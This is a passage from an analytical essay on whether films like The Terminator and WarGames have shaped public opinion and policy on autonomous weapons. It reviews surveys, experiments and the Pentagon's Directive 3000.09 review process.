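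Critics have accused the campaign of appealing to emotion almost since it began. Greg McNeal of Forbes accused it of "scare-mongering" with Hollywood archetypes, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin told the 2014 meeting that its position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Writing as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2020) argued in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that activists had built their public messaging around "Skynet" imagery because it stirs emotion and cuts debate short.

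In the passages Ford quotes, the campaigners argue that machines lack compassion, cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate, and would make mistakes for which nobody would clearly be responsible. The passages contain no reference to Skynet or the Terminator, and apart from the phrase "killer robots", all the science fiction in the paper comes from Ford. His objections about the weapons themselves are stronger, and they don't depend on Cameron's films. He points out that "the sky hardly fell" when armed forces adopted guns like Phalanx and drones that home in on radar, and he doubts that anyone could define autonomous weapons well enough to ban them. He also asks how inspectors would verify a ban when the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one might lie in its software.

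*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) examines why ten years of campaigning had produced no treaty banning autonomous weapons, when campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each succeeded in much less time. Solovyeva and Hynek blame two processes. The message became more emotional and less consistent as more groups joined ("hybridization"), and campaigners attached the issue to other fears and precedents, including science fiction ("grafting"). They argue that this gave a distorted picture of the issue, which let governments "lightly dismiss" the demand for a ban. They do not oppose a ban themselves, and they think the campaign's experts understand the technology well.

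This may well have happened, but the comparison with earlier campaigns does not isolate the effect of the films. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster-munition treaties outside the consensus process in Geneva, and the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Those countries also have strong military reasons to keep their options open on autonomous weapons, and would have resisted a ban whatever its supporters called it.

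Solovyeva and Hynek's account of which existing weapons are autonomous is also debatable. They count a weapon as autonomous only if it can choose and attack human targets with some capacity to adapt or learn, and they exclude Harpy and Patriot because these follow a script. By that standard, the weapons the campaign warned about hardly existed, although some existing weapons already met the Pentagon's definition. Solovyeva and Hynek note that the campaign's description had become more accurate by 2021, when it spoke of sensors determining the object, time and place of an attack. But the campaign kept the name "killer robots", which made the comparison with films very hard to end, even though campaigners had not started it.

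### The protector in American statements

Watts and Bode, whose study of air-defence crews appears above, also compared the United States' written submissions to the CCW between 2014 and 2022 with the stories in the first two Terminator films. They found the films' hopeful stories, which they call stories of "machine guardians", in the submissions. In both the submissions and *Terminator 2*, machines protect people, carry out the commands of human decision-makers and use force with superhuman accuracy. Watts and Bode conclude that people can use the films to oppose regulation as well as to support it.

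The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) argues that new technology could spare civilians. A second US paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), says the key issue is making sure that machines "effectuate the intention of commanders". The United States (2020) later suggested that the experts in Geneva list ways to reduce risks to civilians, including automating the choice and attack of targets "to improve speed, precision, and accuracy".

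It is much harder to show that *Terminator 2* influenced this. Armies wanted controllable, accurate weapons long before 1991, and the law of war requires them to take care to spare civilians. An official who had never seen the film would probably have written much the same papers. The 2018 humanitarian paper draws on "existing State practice", and Lawfare describes the American reasoning as "grounded in concrete examples" of how earlier technologies had protected civilians.

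Parallels between the film and real weapons are also easy to find. The American list of 2020 includes munitions that destroy themselves, and a reader looking for parallels could connect these with the protector's end in a vat of molten steel. Such munitions actually exist because unexploded ones go on killing civilians after a battle. The film also contains things that no defence ministry would want, such as a weapon that disobeys its commander's last order.

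A draft or an interview in which an official mentioned the film would be much better evidence. So would a comparison with American papers on weapons that films have mostly ignored, such as guided artillery shells. If protection, obedience and accuracy are just as prominent in those papers, the Terminator does not explain their prominence in the papers on autonomous weapons. Watts and Bode's reading supports the more modest claim that American diplomats tell a story about autonomous weapons that many people already know from films. That familiarity may make the story more persuasive, but nobody has shown that it does.

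### A film that did change policy

*WarGames* (1983) is a useful contrast because there is a record of what happened after a president watched it. In the film, a teenager uses a home computer and a modem to dial into a military computer, which he mistakes for a games company's, and starts a simulated nuclear war that the machine then tries to fight for real. Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, a date given in The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

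Days later, at a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016), a journalist and historian of cyberwar, reports that Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Officials wrote memos and studies, and fifteen months after his question Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145, on national policy for the security of telecommunications and automated information systems, according to the title given by the Modern War Institute.

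Later accounts, such as New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, mostly repeat Kaplan, so they add little evidence. But Kaplan's account has links from the film to policy that are missing in the American papers on autonomous weapons: a dated viewing, a question about the film, a named official who had to answer it, and a series of documents connecting the answer to the directive.

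The danger shown in *WarGames* was already known when the film came out. The engineer Willis Ware had worried about computer security for more than a decade, according to /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*, and Vessey could confirm the danger within a week because it was real. The government would probably have acted without the film, but later. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* adds that members of Congress saw clips from the film at hearings, and traces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act back to the same events. The link to the Act is less certain, because whoever chose the clips may have wanted to illustrate a worry that Congress already had.

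Reagan's question also left out half of the plot. At the start of *WarGames*, many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a test, so officials give the job to the computer. This half has much more to do with autonomous weapons than the hacking does, and NSDD-145 did not address it.

### Weapons as expectation

Fiction might also affect policy in ways that leave no such record. Bareis and Bächle argue that autonomous weapons exist partly as expectations. They consider weapons completely beyond human control largely a conceptual possibility. Definitions are loose and much of the research is secret, so people fill the gaps with what they imagine, some of it from films. These expectations have real effects. Governments invest because they expect their rivals to, companies advertise what they hope to build, and states can use talk of AI weapons to deter enemies before the weapons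 work.

The definitions that states proposed in Geneva are good evidence for part of this. In 2018 China's delegation suggested that a weapon is autonomous only if there is "no way to terminate" it once it has started. Bareis and Bächle find this as absurd as Germany's demand, in the same year, that such a weapon be self-aware. Skynet would meet both conditions and Phalanx would meet neither. But films are not necessarily the reason for these definitions, which, like the British one, suit a government that wants to keep its weapons.

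Real events can also create expectations about future weapons that shape policy. President Eisenhower founded the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. The agency still describes its purpose as initiating technological surprises rather than being their victim.

Bareis and Bächle also observe that ordinary firearms, which killed 48,830 people in the United States alone in 2021, do far more harm than AI-assisted weapons, yet diplomats don't hold long debates about meaningful human control of firearms. Films may be part of the reason. Another is familiarity, as Bareis and Bächle suggest when they note that the world has had more time to get used to nuclear and chemical weapons.

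Their argument works best for the most advanced systems, which people mostly have to imagine because they can observe so little of them. It works less well for weapons such as Phalanx, which was already in use at sea when *The Terminator* came out.

### Which stories people know

For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary people in France, India, Japan and the United States whether they have the Terminator in mind when they think about weaponised AI. The pollster YouGov put ten questions online to about 510 adults in each country in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers had planned to include China and Russia, but YouGov did not get legal approval from the authorities there.

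The questionnaire described four kinds of story without naming any films. In "dominance", AI gives people smarter weapons, which can attack or protect them. In "uprising", a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. "Alienation" is about what it means to be human and whether machines can learn it, and "gratification" is about machines as companions and guardians. In all four countries, dominance was the most familiar story and, by respondents' own account, the one that most influenced their thinking. Uprising came second for influence everywhere except Japan, where 34 per cent said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India.

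Skynet belongs to the uprising story, so its second place is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that the Terminator is foremost in people's minds. The evidence is limited because the description of dominance would fit a news report or an arms advertisement as easily as a film, and it even fits the protector in *Terminator 2*.

The survey then asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons, and invited them to explain how.

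| Country | Respondents | Did popular culture influence your view of regulation? | Answered "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 508 | 39% yes | 58% |
| India | 510 | 57% yes | 50% |
| Japan | 508 | 51% unsure | 76% |
| United States | 511 | 51% yes | 42% |

In their conclusion, Bode and colleagues list France among the countries where most people reported an influence, but their own figure for France is 39 per cent. The last column is a bigger problem because many people said that films and other fiction had affected their opinion, or might have, but could not say how. A further 15 per cent of the Indian respondents gave unusable answers, some of which AI appears to have written.

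The respondents who did write something often raised concerns other than Skynet. Americans in particular worried that the wrong people would get hold of AI, and respondents in several countries feared that it would malfunction. Both fears are closer to the record of Patriot and Phalanx, or to the plot of *WarGames*, than to a machine uprising. Some respondents in all four countries did link the uprising story to the Terminator, and more than a quarter of the Indian respondents named Indian works, mostly films such as *Robot* (*Enthiran*), which also has a robot revolt. Only a minority tied their support for regulation to anything they had watched. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed".

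They present this as an interpretation of what people wrote and do not claim to have measured causes. They also concede that some of their questions required a lot of introspection. Someone who saw *The Terminator* as a teenager and now dislikes autonomous weapons can hardly know what she would think of them if she had never seen the film.

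## Experiments on whether fiction changes public opinion

People are bad at identifying what has shaped their opinions, so several political scientists have run experiments instead of asking them. They divide people into groups at random, give each group slightly different material and compare the groups' answers. Because only chance decided who saw what, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the material. In his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre wonders whether we would "fear autonomous lethal machines" if science fiction had not prepared us to (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018). The experiments answer only parts of his question.

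### The label "killer robots"

Carpenter ran the earliest of these experiments in May 2013, a few weeks after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose name was meant to attract press attention. The pollster YouGov put two questions to 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex, race, income, politics and military service. Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* gives the exact wording. In the first question, respondents read that people piloted existing drones, but that several nations were developing weapons able to aim and fire "without a human in the loop". In the second, they read about a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill.

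| Question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend toward completely autonomous weapons | 26% (10% strongly) | 55% (39% strongly) | 18% |
| The campaign for a treaty | 53% (33% strongly) | 19% (10% strongly) | 28% |

In the first question, half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half read the campaign's real name. Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference to the answers to either question, and that the differences were within the margin of error. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

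The test is a little narrower than that conclusion, because the words "killer robots" appeared only in the question about the campaign. Carpenter did not test whether they change what people think of the weapons. "Lethal robots" is close, but it sounds more technical. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects. If the name frightened some people and amused others, the totals would hardly change. One reader of her post suspected that the name made the subject seem silly, and Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test this possibility as well.

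She also asked people to explain their answers, and *The Terminator* comes up in the replies she quotes in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). One undecided respondent wrote that the idea "sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Others worried about corrupt people getting hold of the weapons. Supporters most often wanted to protect American troops, but opposition was highest among people on active duty.

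### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

A result of "no difference" is only as informative as the sample is large. Suppose that about half of each group opposes the weapons. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

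By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5 per cent of the time. Here the threshold would be about 6 points for a simple random sample. It was probably nearer 7, because the stated margin of error for Carpenter's whole sample was 3.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,000.

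If a label turned four people in every hundred against the weapons, an experiment of this size would therefore detect the effect about one time in four at best. Detecting a 3-point effect four times out of five would take roughly 4,400 people in each group, nearly nine times as many as Carpenter had.

Her null result rules out a large effect of the label, but not a small one. A small effect would not support the strongest accusation against the campaign, that its language created the public's hostility. If opposition averaged 55 per cent across the two groups and the more alarming words had raised it by 6 points, it would have been about 58 per cent in one group and 52 per cent in the other, so most people would have opposed the weapons under either description.

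### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Kevin Young and Carpenter studied the effect of the films themselves in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, some featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Those who answered the film questions first had science fiction fresh in their minds when asked about the weapons, an effect psychologists call priming.

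Neither the priming nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions mattered only for the most devoted viewers, which Young and Carpenter think explains why so few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views.

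The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, because researchers did not randomly assign people to watch science fiction. Keen viewers may differ from other people in age, education, politics or interest in technology, any of which could affect their opinion of the weapons. Opinion could also influence viewing, if people who already distrust machines enjoy films that confirm their distrust. Statistical controls account only for the differences that the researchers measured.

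Even the direction of the likely bias is hard to guess, because surveys disagree about whether men or women are more favourable to the weapons. Science-fiction fans may include more men than women. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, a 2017 poll, found that 45 per cent of American men and 23 per cent of women supported using the weapons. On those figures, a mostly male audience should be more favourable than average, and the true effect of the films might be larger than it looks. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, however, men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons.

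The stronger reaction of the primed fans is better evidence, because the order of the questions did not depend on who was answering. It suggests that films can affect opinion among people who know them well, at least for the few minutes of a survey. But there were few such people. If a fifth of the sample counted as devoted viewers, about 100 of them would have received each order of questions, and the two groups would have had to differ by about 14 points for a simple comparison to show a significant effect. A finding that appears only in a small subgroup also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

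A 2020 survey seems at first to contradict Young and Carpenter. The National Opinion Research Center questioned 1,900 American adults that March for researchers at the University of Delaware. Of those who often watched science fiction, 67 per cent wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

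The two results can both be true, because one concerns weapons and the other AI in general. A *Star Trek* enthusiast may want more intelligent computers and still dislike the idea of arming them. The Delaware result makes it hard to argue that films about murderous machines turn their audience against AI, but it too is a correlation. In the same survey, users of voice assistants such as Siri were also more likely than non-users to support developing AI (63 per cent against 51). A general liking for new technology may explain both gaps.

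None of these researchers showed anyone a film. Young and Carpenter reminded people of films they might have seen decades earlier, and some of the people who got no reminder had presumably seen *The Terminator* too. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, came closer to what Scharre's question requires by giving people dystopian fiction and comparing them with a control group given none. *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, in The Critical Flame, reports that the people given the fiction were 8 points more likely to say that violent protest or armed rebellion could be justifiable. So stories can change political attitudes, though Carpenter's experiment could only just have detected a change of this size.

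Their subject was rebellion, however, and the violence of the scenes may have affected the result as much as the plot did. A similar experiment on autonomous weapons would show one group *The Terminator*, a second group an equally violent film without robots, and a third group nothing, and would question them all again some weeks later. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners released in 2017, would also be a good candidate because it is about small armed drones rather than a machine uprising.

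### Carpenter and Horowitz on loaded questions

The early surveys also mattered to lawyers because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in 2012 as one reason to ban autonomous weapons, and Carpenter designed her survey partly to find out whether the public felt the revulsion that the organisation described.

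In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of her question and then added scenarios. Without any scenario, 48 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Opposition weakened when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, because opinion depended so much on context.

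Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She said Horowitz's scenarios presented possible advantages as facts and included none of the dangers her respondents had raised, such as civilian deaths or robots going out of control. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had primed people with stories of weapons turning on their masters. She also thought he was measuring the wrong thing. Some people will accept torture if a pollster describes a ticking bomb and assures them that torture works, but this does not show that they have no moral objection to it.

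Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He agreed that scenarios in which the weapons performed worse would probably increase opposition. He also denied that any survey question is neutral. Most people know little about autonomous weapons and may make up an opinion on the spot, and people who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones.

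Horowitz is right that Carpenter's wording was not neutral. Her first question contrasts the new weapons with drones that have a human pilot, which draws attention to the absence of a pilot, and her second describes the treaty by its most attractive aim. Carpenter is also right that Horowitz's scenarios all pushed respondents in one direction. Their results are compatible, as Horowitz noted. Most Americans with an opinion disliked the weapons when they first heard of them, and a fair number changed their minds when someone gave them a reason to.

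How this affects the Martens Clause depends on whether a view must persist against good opposing arguments to count as public conscience, which the clause does not specify. Bode and colleagues also question how much weight public opinion can carry as a legal argument, because so many people in their four-country survey answered "I don't know".

Horowitz later studied the moral objections directly. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that how stable a person's attitude to autonomous weapons is depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether they object to something inherent in the weapon or to its likely results. For an earlier version of the paper, they ran experiments in two waves of a large American election study and found that moral concerns persisted.

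### Accidents, blame and dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports the most detailed test of what people object to in autonomous weapons, an experiment on 999 Americans in June 2022. Respondents read about a United Nations force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village, and respondents chose for its commander between a drone whose pilot picks the target by remote control and one whose computer program picks it. They all read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, but different groups received different information about the risk.

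The control group was told nothing more, and only 7 per cent of them chose the autonomous drone. For the other groups, Rosendorf and colleagues report odds ratios, which we can convert to approximate percentages. Odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one, so 7 per cent gives odds of 7/93, or about 0.075. Telling people that the two drones were equally risky doubled the odds to about 0.15, or 13 per cent. Telling them that the autonomous drone had a modest advantage raised the odds another tenfold, to about 1.5, or roughly 60 per cent.

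| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 65% |

With about 200 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. The jump from the third-to-last row to the second-to-last is far bigger than any effect a label or a reminder of films has produced.

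In a separate survey, 300 people given the same story without figures put the risk of hitting the wrong people at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the control group's dislike of the autonomous drone therefore seems to come from a belief that it would make more mistakes. That belief doesn't explain all of the dislike, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

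Responsibility for deaths affected people's choices less than the diplomatic debate would suggest. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not make them more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by such a drone, but they were no less likely than the other respondents to choose it.

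To study dignity, the researchers surveyed 836 of the original respondents again a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should kill humans, and what people thought of a machine that carries out executions. Those who scored high on concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many of them still chose it when it was safer for civilians. Of the 1,037 respondents, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other. A more common objection was that humans should do the killing. One respondent wrote that if a drone is going to kill people, it "needs to be done by human hands".

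The experiment gave respondents exact error rates from "previous operations" and every reason to believe them. In a real war, critics would dispute the government's figures, and public opinion would probably shift much less. The respondents came from an online panel whose members tend to be younger, more liberal and better educated than other Americans, though quotas corrected some of this.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions fiction only as a possible source of the belief that autonomous machines go wrong. This is plausible, since people could learn that belief from ED-209's demonstration in *RoboCop*, though they could also learn it from a few years of using a computer. Whatever the source, the fear that respondents described was of a drone that cannot tell a civilian from an insurgent. It faded quickly when they were given a favourable statistic, so if films have given people a horror of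 these weapons, most do not hold it very firmly.

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They suspected that earlier experiments had inflated support by making the enemy a terrorist group, so they told some respondents that the enemy was an aggressive state. According to a summary from their research centre in Prague, the enemy's identity made no significant difference, while information about risk shifted opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Support was highest in China.

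### Opinion since the weapons went to war

Opinion was fairly steady before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made military drones familiar to anyone who follows the news. Ipsos asked people in more than twenty countries about using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Its *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019) reports that average opposition rose from 56 per cent in January 2017 to 61 per cent in late 2018, and its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the same 61 per cent two years later. Human Rights Watch and its campaign commissioned the last two polls. Two thirds of the opponents in 2018 agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", and 45 per cent worried about technical failures. Moral objections rank higher here than in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, perhaps because Ipsos gave respondents a list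 that included them.

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports a survey of 1,976 US adults that Morning Consult conducted for ITIF, a technology think tank, on 25 February.

| Date | Source | What Americans were judging | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Carpenter | The trend toward completely autonomous weapons | 26% | 55% |
| Late 2018 | Ipsos | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 24% | 52% |
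| February 2026 | ITIF | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% |

The 62 per cent combines 49 per cent who would research the weapons but not deploy them with 13 per cent who would not even research them. Since the three questions differ, the small fall in support means little. Ipsos found American support of 34 per cent in 2017 and 24 per cent less than two years later, so polls on this subject can move by 10 points without any obvious cause. But there is no sign that the war has made Americans more supportive of these weapons. In the same 2026 survey, 79 per cent said that lethal force should never be used unless a person has made the final decision. Taken literally, this would forbid the automatic mode of Phalanx, which few respondents can have had in mind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous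 Weapons* (2026) describes another Morning Consult poll, taken in early March for an advocacy group, with similar results.

Both polls took place during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI, which may have made people's answers stronger. The effect was probably limited, because 56 per cent of the February sample had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

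The evidence from other countries is more mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, cites a 2015 survey in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones. It also describes a 2024 study in Japan that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology and no significant preference for remote control. But Japanese opposition rose from 48 to 59 per cent between the Ipsos polls of 2018 and 2020–21, so either any softening there is recent or the polls are too noisy to reveal a trend.

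*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a more recent survey. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to choosing targets for air strikes. In every country, people rated a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" the least appropriate. But its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

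People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. Those who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to its military use, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy also tended to support it. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous one.

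Jungherr and colleagues asked people about the risks of AI, including loss of control over our lives and threats to humanity's existence. These questions come closest to the fears that films are supposed to spread. People who worried more about these risks were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the fully autonomous system. The researchers suggest that such people see AI as powerful and do not want their own country to be without it. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, but the result counts against the idea that fear of Skynet leads directly to support for a ban.

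Surveys in Germany show how hard it is to tell whether opinion has changed. In 2018, 72 per cent of Germans told Ipsos that they opposed using autonomous weapons in war, and in 2026 the average German answer on the autonomous defence system was not below the midpoint. The invasion of Ukraine may have changed many minds in between. But Jungherr and colleagues asked about a defensive system aimed at enemy units on a battlefield, which people may have found easier to accept in any year. Asking a large new sample the 2013 or 2018 question word for word would reveal more about changes in opinion than another new questionnaire.

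## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

An American official who wants to buy an autonomous weapon must follow Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets out which weapons need special permission, who can give it, and what the applicant must prove first. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. A 2017 amendment only corrected titles and references (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012), so Scharre (2023) calls the version of 25 January 2023 the first major update.

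Garamone (2023) wrote in the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that "the core of the directive remains unchanged." The Pentagon revised the directive partly because it has to cancel, extend or revise its directives every ten years. Horowitz also mentions the war in Ukraine, where jamming had shown the weakness of drones that depend on a radio link.

### A proposed weapon's path through the rules

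Suppose the Army wants a drone that can attack any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, with no radio contact after launch. The directive applies because the drone is armed and guided. It would not apply to a cyber weapon, an unarmed vehicle, or a missile that a soldier steers by wire.

The drone is also autonomous, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group". The same hardware would need no senior review if the Army intended crews to use it only against tanks they had already picked out. Because the need for review depends on intended use, the Department of Defense has two rules to guard against abuse. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous, and commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

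Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review. The largest group is operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as Phalanx does. Supervised weapons that protect crewless vehicles and vessels on operations are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, which are equipment, not people. A gun that guards a base by shooting down rockets needs no senior review, but one that selects and shoots intruders does. Whoever claims an exemption is supposed to document it before formal development and again before fielding.

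The tank-hunting drone fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for targets and nobody supervises it. Senior officials must therefore approve it twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
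| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, tactics and training allow it |
| Preventing failures | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Testers have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
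| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The drone could meet the requirement on time and area fairly easily, since it can carry a clock and a map. Accounting for the risk to non-targets would be harder, because both sides in a war may use the same model of tank, and a wrecked tank can look much like a working one. The officials don't have to insist on the lowest possible risk, because in the glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

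An approval covers only the weapon that the officials examined. The drone needs both reviews again if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", which could matter a good deal for software that engineers update often.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and for a legal review by the service that buys the weapon, so on a plain reading the drone would still have to meet those.

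### The tanks that scatter

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also change during an attack. In Just Security's example of the drone swarm, the attack looks semi-autonomous when a brigade launches it, because a person has chosen a specific formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. Just Security argues that once the tanks have scattered, searching for them one by one would break the link to that human decision, even if the drones stayed in the area where the brigade sent them.

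That link could be weak. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres (π × 10²). Terrain and roads would reduce the area, and the crews may not have set off at once. But a drone that finds a tank of the right model in that circle cannot tell from the tank's appearance whether it was in the formation. In practice the drone would be attacking a type of tank, and the directive treats a weapon that does this as autonomous.

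In a similar case, the glossary counts homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if their users' tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the targets an operator selected. A swarm that flies for two minutes to an isolated formation might well meet this condition, and one that flies for twenty minutes probably would not, but the Pentagon gives no figure for how high the probability must be.

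The directive is clearer about what the drones should do next. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The drones could send back pictures and wait for someone to choose again. If the enemy were jamming their radios, they would have to break off the attack, which would be a serious setback for the brigade and a strong reason to want drones that can search by themselves. The brigade could have such drones only if the Pentagon had first reviewed them as autonomous weapons. It is still unsettled when a scattered formation stops being a specific group, and Just Security reasonably wants the Pentagon to say how tightly bound such a group must be.

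### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had the features that trigger a review, or the deputy secretary had waived it. The first explanation seems more likely for most programmes, since defensive guns are exempt and experiments do not need senior approval until they are about to enter formal development.

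Officials have said less about these reviews since the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI who said in August 2023, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. At least one weapon had therefore probably entered the process by then, but the public does not know which one or whether it passed. A month later, a spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon or explain why. In June 2026 DefenseScoop still found the department "largely unforthcoming".

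The directive lets three officials authorise an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon will not discuss whether they have done so. The text therefore does not support what Just Security takes to be its natural reading, that the military does not currently authorise such a weapon. Just Security also notes that nobody has reported an American deployment of one.

Congress has passed three successive annual defence laws, listed by the Congressional Research Service, that require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive, to report every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to notify them of waivers. For each waiver, the Pentagon must explain in writing within 30 days why it granted the waiver, what weapon it covers and how long it will last (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).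 The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. These rules mainly inform members of Congress, who may or may not share the information.

### Horowitz on a rule that both sides misread

Horowitz used to direct the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives requests for senior review. He says people misunderstood the 2012 version of the directive in opposite ways. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people inside the Pentagon believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons.

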